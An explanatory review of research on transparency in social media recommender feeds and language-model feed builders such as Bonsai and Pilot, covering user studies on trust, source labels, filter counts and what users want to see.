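# What users need to see inside a recommender system in order to trust it

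## How does a feed choose what to show, and which parts can a user see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for a particular person. These systems fill the main screens of Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. Meta, which owns Facebook, says it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could browse in one session.

Recommender systems mostly infer what people want from what they do, but some newer ones also take requests in ordinary language. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the social network Bluesky and notes that the major platforms are beginning to experiment with the idea. Users who type a request have to work out whether the system did what they asked, a problem that users who only scroll don't have.

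### From the pool of posts to the screen

A user might type "more climate research, no party politics". Meta and X have each published a description of the systems that such a request would have to pass through. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, groups and pages that a person follows. X describes its "For You" feed alongside the code, in a version dated 15 May 2026. Neither description covers typed instructions, so the climate request is used here only to illustrate how the systems work.

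The software begins by gathering a candidate set, the pool of items it will filter and rank. Facebook collects what the user's friends, groups and pages have posted, leaving out posts flagged for breaking its rules. X collects recent posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers. It finds these by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. If the climate reader follows no climate scientists and their history is all football, the pool may hold hardly any climate research, and ranking cannot add posts to the pool.

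A filtering stage then removes items according to set rules. X drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted. A rule such as "no party politics" seems to belong here, though a list of muted words is a crude way to express it. Muting "Labour" could remove a study of labour markets in coal towns but let through an attack on a minister that doesn't name a party.

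Then a model scores the remaining posts. Facebook first runs a lightweight model that cuts the pool to about 500 posts, and heavier models make predictions about those. X's model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting its author, and a weighted sum of these estimates gives the post's score. X has removed all hand-written measures of relevance, so the model learns relevance from the user's past engagement. Political posts may therefore score well for a user who has spent a year arguing with politicians, whatever instruction the user has typed, unless the calculation also includes that instruction.

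Both companies rank posts by score, but they also spread out similar ones. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. A climate scientist who posts ten times a day will therefore drop in the ranking, and a user counting climate posts could easily think the feed is ignoring their instructions.

The user normally sees only the final order of posts. The feed doesn't show which posts never entered the pool, which ones a filter removed, or which one ranked 400th. If no party politics appears, the user can't tell whether the filter worked or there was little to filter because parliament was in recess.

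### What people do and what they say they want

The scoring models use engagement signals, which are behaviours, such as liking a post or watching a video, that a system uses to infer what someone wants. Meta's list for Facebook includes the seconds a user spends on status updates and how often they scroll quickly past the same friend's posts. For posts from accounts the user does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* also lists signals such as screenshots and private shares. A stated preference, such as the climate request, is what a person says they want to see.

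Engagement signals take no effort from the user, and ranking by them keeps people on the platform. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter and Meta. As of November 2021, a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed had about 38% fewer impressions per day. In Meta's 2020 experiments, semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want to see the tweets that engagement ranking picks for them. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in the United States, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and marked whether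 they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) higher overall, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. Both differences are small, though politics, the one topic on which engagement ranking did worse than recency, is also the topic our climate reader wants removed.

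Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with them no more than with low-quality ones. Kim and colleagues had screened out four people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. One participant had once liked a conspiracy post and then received many more.

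Users' stated preferences can be biased too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side.

### Living with a feed whose workings are out of sight

Many people once did not know that their feed was filtered. The best-known evidence comes from Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, who brought 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, into a laboratory. Social Science Space dates the sessions to between April and November 2013. The researchers first asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed, as Facebook then called its feed.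 From this and related questions, they judged that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These people thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers roughly matched the group to the US population on gender, age, race and income, but the sample was local and not random, so the 62.5% cannot be generalized to all Facebook users.

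Participants then opened FeedVis, an application the researchers had built for the study. One column listed every story their friends had posted, and the column beside it listed the stories Facebook had actually shown. A second view sorted friends by how much of what they posted appeared in the feed. Some discoveries were painful. Seven people had assumed that a friend never posted, and others had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign of distance. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," one said. When invited to correct the results, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different visibility category, but only 17% of the stories.

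People who knew that Facebook filtered their feed did not differ notably from those who didn't in years on the site or number of friends, but they used it more actively. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they had access to statistics on how many users each post reached. None of the six who had never adjusted a feed setting knew. Because the groups were this small and there was no control group, it is hard to say whether tinkering with the feed leads to awareness or awareness leads to tinkering.

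People who know that a filter exists still have to guess its rules. Researchers call a user's informal idea of how the system works a folk theory. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a companion paper on 40 Facebook users, identified ten folk theories, some unexpected. People act on these theories. After the study, a few FeedVis participants began liking more posts so that a friend would keep appearing, and one ignored certain people to make them disappear from the feed. Eslami and colleagues also mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed commercial words would raise the posts' ranking. A wrong theory can survive a long time because the feed changes every day anyway, and users can mistake some of those changes for effects of their own actions.

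Later surveys of awareness do not show a trend, because researchers asked different populations different questions. In a 2025 Euroconsumers survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, summarised by the Lisbon Council, 42% reported not noticing that algorithms shape their feeds. *Awareness of Algorithmic Selection and Attitudes in Switzerland* found that 66% of Swiss internet users felt they were shown content similar to what they had viewed before, though having that impression is not quite the same as knowing that a filter exists. In *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher sorted Norwegians into six groups, ranging from those unaware of algorithms to those critical of them.

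*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) describes how research moved from whether people were aware of feed algorithms to the gap between users' beliefs and how feeds actually work, and then to how people struggle to make sense of algorithms they live with. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study already assumed their feeds were based on engagement. People can know this without knowing what a particular button does. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations.

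### Four things a system can reveal

"Transparency" can mean several kinds of visibility, and a user who has one of them may lack the rest. For the climate reader they look like this:

| What the system reveals | What the climate reader would see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The final order of posts | Whether the request played any part in it |
| The reason for one item | A note under a post: "because you follow this glaciologist" | Why other posts are missing |
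| The procedure | The sources searched, the rules for removal, the factors in the ranking | How far the request changed today's feed |
| The effect of the user's own input | The same feed with and without the request | Which step produced the difference |

FeedVis also showed users the posts that Facebook had left out of their feeds, but it did not explain why they were left out. Some platforms, including Instagram and LinkedIn, now explain why individual items appear. In *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults about which of these explanations they find in their feeds and how they experience them.

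The pages from Meta and X describe a procedure, but only in general terms that are the same for every reader. Fuller procedural transparency shows how items are gathered, filtered and ranked, and how a user's own settings affect each step. El Malki and colleagues made it one of their design goals. In 2015, Eslami and colleagues had already observed that interfaces rarely gave people clear enough feedback to understand what their own actions did. Procedural transparency is the most direct of the four for someone who has just typed an instruction, because it addresses the question they have.

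### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Changing the interface can raise trust without changing the underlying system, and the system can improve without anyone noticing. El Malki and colleagues point to earlier research in which transparency itself fostered misplaced trust.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between trust in a system's competence and trust in the motives behind its design, a distinction they borrow from research on risk communication. The climate reader may suspect that the software cannot tell a paper on carbon prices from a party broadcast, or that it can but the company leaves some quarrels in because they hold attention. Better classification would settle only the first doubt. One of the dissatisfied participants in the study expressed the second: "The platform pushes popular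 stuff that isn't necessarily what I want." A participant among the most satisfied said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content," but this is at best half true on any platform that ranks posts by engagement.

This is why a feed can be relevant without being honest. It is relevant if users like what it shows, and honest if the software does what the company's statements and the controls lead them to believe. Facebook's News Feed in 2013 did fairly well on relevance. More than half of the FeedVis participants came to appreciate the filter during the session, many of them after seeing how much of the hidden material was other people's birthday greetings. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. But the woman who had thought she was not close to her friend had stopped using Facebook. She wrote that "I felt like I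 was being lied to" and that the company had neither shown her everything nor made its actions explicit.

The climate reader could be in a similar position and never find out. If they were already clicking on climate papers before they typed their request, a system that discarded the request would still show them plenty of climate research, and they could reasonably be satisfied with the results.

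## What do people ask to see once a feed promises to follow their instructions?

The climate reader could not tell whether the system had followed their request. Fifteen Bluesky users who made feeds with Bonsai in the summer of 2025 had more information. El Malki and colleagues had designed Bonsai partly to show users how their words became a feed, and users could open a page listing each feed's sources, rules and ranking style, but they still wanted to see more. Their complaints are probably the most direct evidence available on what people look for after telling a feed what to do, though the group was small and unusual.

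### How Bonsai turns a request into a feed

Bonsai has four stages: planning, sourcing, curating and ranking. During planning, OpenAI's GPT-4o language model reads the user's description and drafts a list of sources and a set of short rules. The sources can be accounts, hashtags, searches, lists, other people's feeds or "starter packs", which are ready-made sets of accounts. The rules cover what to include and what to limit, and each has a strength, so "no party politics" could mean "never show" or only "show less often". The user can edit the sources, the rules and their strengths.

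To find sources, the model writes five to eight single-word search terms. The software searches for them in the titles and descriptions of 1,277 feeds, 205 starter packs and 300 lists, which the researchers collected from two online directories. For the climate reader, the terms might be "climate", "research" and "science". A feed called "Ice core diary" would turn up only if its description contained one of those words.

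In the sourcing stage, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source for a new feed, none more than 96 hours old, then checks for new posts every half hour. If a climate scientist announced a paper a week ago, the new feed won't include the announcement, however relevant it is.

GPT-4o then curates the posts by comparing each one, including its pictures, with the user's rules and scoring it from 0 to 10. Posts on a strongly preferred topic get 8 to 10, posts on a preferred topic get 5 to 7, posts that no rule covers get 3 or 4, and posts on a topic the user wants less often get 1 or 2. Posts on a topic the user never wants to see get 0, and Bonsai removes them.

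El Malki and colleagues print the prompt that the model received, and it differs a little from this description. For example, a post on a preferred topic can score as low as 4. More importantly, the prompt instructs the model to include neutral posts "liberally" for the sake of diversity and, when in doubt about one, to give it a 3 and keep it. The climate reader could therefore find a post about sourdough that none of their rules had let in. The stated reason is to prevent echo chambers, but the user never asked for this instruction, and it does not appear among the settings that users could see.

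The ranking stage uses a weighted Borda count, a method of merging several rankings into one. Bonsai ranks the posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity, where popularity is the number of likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies. It then adds up each post's three positions, using weights that sum to 1:

total = w₁ × position by relevance + w₂ × position by popularity + w₃ × position by recency

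The post with the lowest total goes to the top. Users set the weights by choosing one of four styles: "Balanced" gives the three rankings equal weight, "Focused" favours relevance, "Fresh" favours recency and "Trending" favours popularity.

The choice between Balanced and Focused can matter more than the wording of the request. Suppose a paper on sea ice ranks 5th for relevance, 1,900th for popularity and 600th for recency, while a cat video that matches none of the reader's rules ranks 400th, 20th and 300th. Balanced weights the three ranks equally, giving the paper a total of 835 and the cat video 240. Lower totals place higher in the feed, so the cat video appears above the paper. If Focused gave relevance a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each (invented figures), the totals would be 254 for the paper and 352 for the cat video, and the paper would appear first.

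Equal weights also give the signals slightly unequal influence. The published pseudocode ranks only the admitted posts by relevance, but it ranks every gathered post, including rejected ones, by popularity and recency. If the system gathers 2,600 posts and admits 1,600, the lowest possible position is 1,600 for relevance and 2,600 for popularity. A reader who chose Balanced and saw few climate papers might well blame the language model for misunderstanding their request, even if the ranking was the cause.

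### Fifteen people, thirty-six feeds

The study ran from 29 July to 29 August 2025. Participants used Bonsai for a median of 11 days (range 6 to 25) and gave a 45-minute interview at the start and end. The researchers recruited mainly through Bluesky and Slack groups. They tried to recruit outside universities, but 14 of the 15 participants were academics. Five already used custom feeds.

Participants built 36 feeds in total and regenerated them 103 times. Fifteen feeds included an instruction to remove or reduce something. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky but still saw posts about politics. With Bonsai, this person could see colleagues' research posts without their political ones. Another was glad to like and repost things without worrying about what the feed would learn from it.

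Four people put serious work into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile, and five were content with roughly what they got at the start. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either stopped using it or built a different one. One of the six had asked for people living nearby and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no location data and could not suggest accounts based on existing ones, but it produced a feed anyway without making clear that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

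El Malki and colleagues also checked whether the feeds matched the requests. Seven annotators each judged 60 posts from 14 randomly selected feeds against the prompts users had written. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better (26% "perfectly relevant" and 44% "relevant") and 16% not relevant, and said another 7% should have been excluded. An eighth annotator relabelled some of the posts, and agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

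That is a decent result for a prototype, but in a feed of 50 posts, 7% is three or four posts that the user had asked not to see. The check also covered only the posts that Bonsai let through, and nobody counted the good posts it had removed.

Participants understood the general process well. One described the sources, the include and exclude rules and the three-part ranking almost exactly as the researchers do. Many could also connect posts to their preferences, and one reported, "I could backtrace most of what I saw to what I particularly said." But participants couldn't work out which source a post had come from. Anyone who reads a post about quantum computing can see that it fits a request for quantum computing, but the same post could have come from any of a dozen sources. Even when a post fits a preference, the user is still guessing about how it got there, because the model may have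 included it as neutral filler.

### Where a post came from and which rule let it in

Participants did make these demands, but the study can't show how common they are or how many people would have raised them unasked. El Malki and colleagues do not count how many people made each demand, and the ones they quote come from one or two participants each. The follow-up interview included questions about why certain content appeared and how clear the effect of a change was. The team also steered later interviews towards transparency because the topic was producing good material.

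Participants wanted to know a post's source so they could adjust their feeds. One didn't know whether to remove or boost the searches Bonsai had set up, "because I don't know what they're doing behind the scenes." With a source on every post, this person could have spotted a search that was bringing in most of the junk and deleted it. The choice of sources affects the quality of the feed. Another participant spent five extra minutes adding accounts by hand and said that this "sharpened the feed dramatically."

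A source label would not show what else the source had offered, or why this post ranked third rather than thirtieth. It can also mislead. If a post arrives through three sources and the label names only one, the user may delete that source and keep seeing the same posts.

The second participant who complained about sources also wanted to know why Bonsai had chosen a particular post, without having to guess. This participant was asking for full provenance, a record of both the source and the rules that brought an item into the feed. With that record, the climate reader could discover that "climate research" was matching posts about the political climate, and reword the rule. But the record would not show them the climate papers that the rule should have admitted and didn't.

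In older kinds of custom feed, it is easy to name the rule that selected a post. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who create feeds for Bluesky, describes how they commonly start with keyword patterns and often move on to lists of approved accounts. A post appears in such a feed because it contains a keyword such as "glacier" or because its author is on the list, and the software can report which reason applies.

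Bonsai can't do the same, because its model judges a post against all the rules at once and returns only "no" or "yes" with a number. To show which rule decided, the designers would have to run a separate check for each rule, which would take much more computation, or have the model generate an explanation, which might not be accurate. For the sourdough post, the correct label would be something like "none of your rules; added for variety".

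One live feed already offers some of this. *MySky*, a September 2026 post by Jonathan Stray on the website of AT Protocol, the open standard that Bluesky runs on, describes a feed with more than 60,000 daily users. The feed's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where each post came from and how much each ranking component contributed to its position. Users can adjust every stage, including the balance between predicted engagement and how constructive a post is. MySky does not yet score posts against a description in the user's own words, which Stray lists as coming soon, so the panel has not yet had to show how a typed instruction led the feed to include a post.

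### What the filters took out

Users can't see labels on posts that the feed has left out. One participant wanted to see how many posts remained after each step, imagining 3,000 reduced to 2,000, to understand what had been removed. The example below uses invented figures to show how this might look for the climate reader, who has now added a rule against adverts.

| Step | Posts removed | Posts left |
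|---|---|---|
| Gathered from 35 sources | – | 3,000 |
| Duplicates | 400 | 2,600 |
| "No party politics" | 900 | 1,700 |
| "No adverts" | 100 | 1,600 |
| Not about climate research | 1,280 | 320 |
| Ranked below the top 50 | 270 | 50 |

The reader can now see that the politics rule is working, in the sense that it removes a lot of posts, which the finished feed didn't show. If the number beside the rule were zero, either there was no politics to remove or the rule had failed, and the reader could tell which by looking at the feed. The table also shows where a shortage begins. If only 40 posts about climate research had reached the end, with few lost along the way, the reader would know to look for better sources rather than change the rules.

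To judge whether the rule removed the right posts, the reader needs to see some of the 900. Suppose they open a random 20 and find that four concern climate research. That would suggest about 180 such posts among the 900, compared with the 320 that survived, though with so small a sample anything from about 50 to 390 is plausible. Some of the 180 might be studies of how a carbon tax affected emissions, which the reader would be sorry to lose, while others might be parties boasting about new research funding. Only the reader can decide which of these count as "party politics".

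The counts also depend on the order of the steps, because a post that breaks two rules is removed by whichever rule runs first. If the software checked for climate research first, 520 of the 2,600 posts would pass. The politics rule would then remove 180 of those and the advert rule 20, leaving the same 320. The count beside "No party politics" would fall from 900 to 180 with no change to the rule or the feed. A reader comparing two feed builders by their counts could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

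The table starts with the 3,000 posts in the pool, so it doesn't show posts that never entered the pool. A paper is missing from the table if the planning stage didn't find its source, or if that source had already supplied its 100 posts.

Even so, Bonsai's users could have guessed from a table like this that GPT-4o was following an instruction other than their own. Under the prompt it actually received, most of the 1,280 posts unrelated to climate would have stayed in with a score of about 3, so users would have seen a number close to zero where they expected the largest one in the table.

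### The model and the code

The participant who wanted the numbers also wanted to know which model Bonsai used, and was "a little bit skeptical" without that information. Bonsai used GPT-4o for both planning and curating, which the researchers chose partly because their university had credits for it.

Naming the model takes a developer almost no effort. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) identifies Anthropic's Claude as the model behind Attie, a feed builder that also takes requests in plain language. Jay Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive, unveiled it in March 2026. A user who knows the model can look up which company built it and how well it reads images or handles Spanish. If the developer gives the exact version, a user whose feed changes overnight can check whether the model changed too.

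Two feed builders can use the same model and give it opposite instructions, one telling it to keep neutral posts and the other to drop them. The user would see the same model name on both feeds.

Several participants also doubted that any language model could do the job. One who worked on language technology hesitated while writing prompts, wondering, "is this actually going to work?" Another felt uneasy about giving too many instructions, unsure whether current models could distinguish such fine differences. These doubts date from August 2025 and concern a model that OpenAI had released in 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so the doubts are a poor guide to what a feed builder can do at the end of 2026. They still mattered at the time, because people who expect a model to fail may ask less of it. Switching to a better model also would not have shown participants which source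 a post came from.

The participant who asked for open code had been able to trace most posts back to their own words, but wanted to be sure "that you don't manipulate the things that I tell" Bonsai. The doubt was about motives rather than competence. Bonsai's code would show the scoring prompt, the instruction to keep neutral posts and the triple weight on reposts, and nothing else the participants asked for would reveal all three. Users don't have to read the code themselves, as long as someone competent does and can report any problems.

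Bonsai's open code doesn't show how GPT-4o judges a particular post, because the model itself is closed. The code also doesn't show what happened to one user's feed on one day, or confirm that the published version is the one that runs. MySky publishes its code, including its engagement models, and also has the panel for individual posts. Having both makes sense because the code shows the general rules and the panel shows how they applied to a single post.

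These demands all concern single posts or single rules. Users of *PILOT* (2025), another prototype for building feeds, also wanted to change the mix of posts in the feed as a whole, such as by making it more diverse, but none of the controls let them ask for this.

### What casual users wanted in 2022

Three years before the Bonsai study, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, asked a similar question of people who used feeds made by the platforms. In *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), 30 casual users of platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and TikTok helped design a report in which a company would explain its recommendation algorithm. They sorted 14 topic cards by how important it was to them to know about each topic. Two of the cards, "What content do I NOT see due to automated curation?" and "What automated curation systems are being used?", are close to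 what Bonsai's users later asked for.

The 30 participants cared most about what personal data a platform collected and how it used that data to choose content. They were curious about what a platform inferred about them without being told, and wanted to know what data came from or went to other companies. They wanted to know what they couldn't change as much as what they could. They also liked worked examples. One participant praised a privacy policy for explaining that a search for mountain bikes might lead to an advert for sports equipment.

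The users understood that algorithms hid some posts from them, but this did not worry them much. They had little interest in technical detail and thought they already knew who benefited ("It's the advertisers," one said).

Sixteen of the 30 participants came back to try four mock-up reports from an imaginary platform. One report let them change the data about a user and watch the recommendations change. People enjoyed it, although one person expected to play with it only once. Since there was no real algorithm behind the screens, the sessions can be used to judge what people found appealing and understandable, but not whether they would have spotted a false report.

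The two groups disagree most clearly about missing posts, and the simplest explanation is that they were in different situations. Someone who types "no party politics" has created a filter and wants to know whether it works, whereas someone scrolling through TikTok hasn't asked for anything to disappear. The same explanation applies to personal data, which matters much more in a feed built from a person's behaviour than in one built from a paragraph they wrote.

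Education explains less than it first appears to. Luria recruited through an online research platform, and 25 of the 30 participants had at least a college degree. They also scored 5.6 out of 7 on a measure of attitudes to technology. Diagrams would not have put these people off, yet most of them skipped the technical parts. The studies also differ in date and in who ran the feed. People may have asked fewer questions about data because they were dealing with university researchers rather than Facebook. To separate these causes, someone would have to give casual users a feed builder and ask them the same questions, which neither study did.

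### How far do the academics' demands carry?

*To Explain Or Not To Explain* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2025) offers some hints from interviews with 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. They wanted explanations mainly when something unfamiliar appeared, and wanted them short and free of jargon. Like Luria's participants, they also wanted to know how the platform used their data. Most had never seen explanations of this kind, so they were predicting what they would want. The paper cites web pages accessed in November 2022, so the interviews may be about as old as Luria's.

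A source label would suit these people as well as it would the academics, particularly on posts from strangers. The Bonsai user who asked for local accounts found the first feed overwhelming because everything in it came from people they didn't know. A label such as "From your search for 'zines'" is short, contains no jargon and appears just when a post surprises someone. A table of removals is harder to imagine on Facebook, at least for people who have never asked it to remove anything.

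Some users would rather have a process that needs no explanation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, asked eleven users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, about their feeds. Most of these feeds show posts in chronological order, and eight of the users liked this order because it was transparent. One explained that after 12 hours away she could catch up on exactly those 12 hours. She could check by scrolling that nothing was missing, which is what the Bonsai participant wanted the removal counts for. A feed that picks 50 posts out of 3,000 can't offer the same check. These eleven users had chosen a network known for not ranking by engagement, so their preference is unsurprising.

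Requests for a model's name and for open code seem the least likely to come from ordinary users, but a journalist or a rival developer can use such information on everyone's behalf. Luria's participants plainly said they wanted to be told what the system cannot do, a wish that gets too little emphasis in the Bonsai interviews. The person who asked for local accounts needed to know those limits more than they needed any source label. El Malki and colleagues also write that future versions should communicate such limits more clearly.

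The fifteen also differed from most people in that they had volunteered to try a tool built on a language model. Many Bluesky users want nothing to do with one. According to *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026), the replies to Graber's announcement of Attie were largely hostile. Annoyed people are more likely to reply, so the replies may not represent Bluesky users as a whole, but people with this attitude are unlikely to have signed up for Bonsai. One user told Graber, "Thanks, we're good, no need to explain it further." Someone who feels that way may only want to know whether the feed uses a language model at all, which Bonsai's volunteers already knew.

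## How do people judge whether their instructions were carried out?

Most of Bonsai's users could tell that a post matched something they had asked for, even when they couldn't tell how it had got into their feed. People check most feeds in much the same way, by scrolling and deciding whether the result looks right. The September 2026 version of *PILOT* examines this most closely, in two studies of a feed builder for Bluesky. Participants talked through what they expected each change to do, so the researchers could follow how they judged the results.

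In the first study, seven people built feeds on topics they chose, in sessions of about an hour. They used filters, which keep or remove posts by keyword or author, and weights, which move matching posts up or down. Some said that seeing the feed change right after an edit gave them confidence. This worked best with filters, whose effects are obvious, and worst with weights, which only change the order of posts.

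One participant saw a post in a language they couldn't read, guessed which source had supplied it and removed that source. The feed didn't change, and they moved on. They may have picked the wrong source, or the removal may have failed, but the feed would have looked the same either way. Another participant wanted less politics but couldn't think of keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors. A feed like that can look as if it follows an instruction about politics, even though the participant only told the software to rank certain authors lower.

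### Three sets of controls over the same ranking

For the second study, the researchers built three sets of controls, each adding to the previous one. Ten people tried all three in a video session of about 75 minutes. They began each round with the same five sources, which the researchers had picked to suit them, and the same software ranked the posts throughout. A language model could suggest rules for users to accept, but it never scored a post.

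| Set | What users could do | What users could see | Trusted the tool to interpret their requests | Said the controls got in the way of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Choose sources and press one of four preference buttons on a post | A notice of what each press had recorded | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Middle | Also filter by keyword or author, and type requests | Also a list of their stored preferences, which they could edit | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
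| Full | Also match posts by topic, set weights, click on a topic inside a post and return to an earlier state | Also what each rule had done, why a post had appeared and where posts were missing | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

All ten people started with the basic set. Five then used the middle set followed by the full one, and the other five did the reverse. Eight of the ten worked or studied in science or technology, and two had also taken part in the first study. The researchers use the ratings only as description, which is sensible because with ten people a difference of two or three could easily be chance.

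### Too much of what they asked for

Six of the ten noticed a problem by reading the feed, and each time the feed had moved in the right direction but too far. One participant marked a few food posts as preferred and got a feed of almost nothing but food. Another remarked that the feed had "very quickly captured what my stance on politics is", and decided to avoid the strongest button from then on.

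Pilot's scoring formula makes overshoot easy:

score = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + the sum of the weights the post matches

Here g controls how fast posts sink as they age, and the "Balanced" setting uses 1.8. On that setting, a weight of +2 on climate puts every climate post less than about four hours old above every post without a weight, even one published a second ago. A weight of +5 does the same for climate posts up to about 30 hours old. Raising the weight 2.5-fold lengthens this window more than sevenfold because the formula uses the logarithm of a post's age. If the sources post often, the climate reader could scroll through many screens of climate posts before reaching anything else.

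Few people would guess this from a plus and a minus button, and three of the seven people in the first study were comfortable changing weights by five or more at a time. The researchers don't attribute the overshoot to the formula, though. Some of it probably came from the preference buttons, because the software had to infer what the user was reacting to. Seven of the ten participants saw it identify the right topic but interpret it too broadly or too narrowly.

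Overshoot is also the easiest kind of error for readers to see. They can see when there is too much food in their feed, but nothing shows them that a paper was wrongly removed. The six cases therefore reflect what people can notice as much as what goes wrong. Pilot accounts for this by requiring a closer topic match to remove a post than to include one, because users can see and correct an inclusion that is too broad.

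People notice that a filter has removed posts from their feed only when it removes a lot of them. One participant excluded a dietary term by keyword, which emptied their feed. When they changed the rule to match by topic, the posts came back. Another participant wrote a filter that matched nothing, so their feed looked the same as it would with no filter. That participant discovered the problem only because the full set displayed the number of matches.

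Five participants ran small experiments, such as reversing a preference and refreshing the feed. This is a good method, and it works unusually well in Pilot because the software keeps the same pool of posts for up to two hours and ranks it by fixed rules. A change in the feed therefore usually comes from the user's edit. On an ordinary feed, new posts arrive between refreshes, so the same experiment gives much weaker evidence.

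Even a successful test doesn't show what the software has learned. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the software recorded a dislike of art and design. If those posts had all been about art, they would have become rarer, and the button would have seemed to work. The participant might not have noticed the mistake until weeks later, when they realized they were also seeing fewer art posts in languages they could read.

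After each press, Pilot showed a notice of what it had recorded, so a careful user could have caught this at once. But participants were evenly split on whether the notice let them see into the system or was just another notification to dismiss. One compared it to being told that somebody had liked a post.

### Why a list of rules did worst

The middle set showed people much more than the basic set, but fewer of them trusted it. The researchers think this is because it showed what the software had recorded but not what effect those records had. One participant who asked for academic papers got a rule for the keyword "academic" and complained that the tool "just rephrased what I wrote". Another pointed out that no real paper in their field would contain the words "quantum physics".

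A list like this can make a failure more obvious without helping to explain it. Suppose the climate reader's list contains the rule "exclude: party politics", matched word for word. Almost no political post contains that phrase, so the feed stays full of politics. The rule looks correct, so the reader can't tell whether it matched nothing or the software ignored it. A count of zero beside the rule, which the full set includes, would have shown that it matched nothing. The basic set shows no written rule, so the reader wouldn't have seen a contradiction at all.

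Participants also found this kind of uncertainty tiring. Four of the ten rated a set with fewer features as more demanding than one with more. One of them said the middle set "gave the appearance" of delivering what they wanted, but they then had to adjust it by hand. Another spent longer on their feed with richer controls but felt it took less effort because they could be so precise, and described it as "effort that I like."

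The middle set's low score may have other causes. The full set could match posts by meaning, so its rules probably worked better, which may be why people trusted it more. Half of the participants also used the middle set right after the full one, and four of those five named a feature they wanted back. In interviews, though, participants described the middle set much as the researchers do, which gives the researchers' explanation some support. A cleaner test would add match counts to the middle set and change nothing else. Trust might then fall further, since users would see how badly keywords performed.

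More detail didn't make the software much more predictable. Seven people agreed that they could predict the result of a change with the basic set, six with the middle set and seven with the full set. With the basic set, people didn't know what a button meant, and with the middle set, they didn't know what a rule would match. With the full set, they could see every rule and still not know how the rules would combine.

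### Totals, but no sums on every post

Bonsai's users had asked to see how many posts remained after each step. Pilot's full set nearly provided this, and participants liked its totals without reservation. One participant saw how much of the pool the rules had hidden and said, "this is showing me what my feed actually is." Another looked at a ranking of their most influential rules and worked out, as they could not have by scrolling, that the filters were having most of the effect and the weights very little.

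The participant whose filter matched nothing had been about to add more. Without such figures, they said, "you just start piling on filters." Another participant asked for a periodic summary before the researchers had shown them one.

Numbers attached to single posts were much less popular. Six people didn't want them while reading, although they approved of transparency in principle. One said, "If I'm scrolling I'm not trying to do math," but later in the session praised the same explanation for showing how the system worked. Five said they would open an explanation only if something looked wrong.

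This fits how they found problems. If the climate reader's feed seems fine, a breakdown of the score under each post is clutter. Once the feed fills up with party broadcasts, the reader first needs to know which rule is responsible, and a total for each rule shows this faster than fifty separate breakdowns. The breakdowns become useful afterwards, when the reader wants to know why a particular broadcast got through.

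Two participants still had no way to see what would happen if they changed a rule, because the explanations covered only why a post had appeared. A preview could show this, for example by listing the posts that would enter and leave the top 50 if the climate weight rose from +2 to +5. Pilot could produce such a list with fairly little computation, because it can rank its stored pool again without fetching new posts.

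### Failed repairs and preference debt

People lost patience quickly when they tried to fix something and the fix appeared to fail. One participant meant to press "rarely show" on a post but pressed the button for the post below. The unwanted post came back after a refresh. The participant said that if a real feed did this, they would not want to return, because "it feels like my efforts are going to waste." They said they would give it about two more chances.

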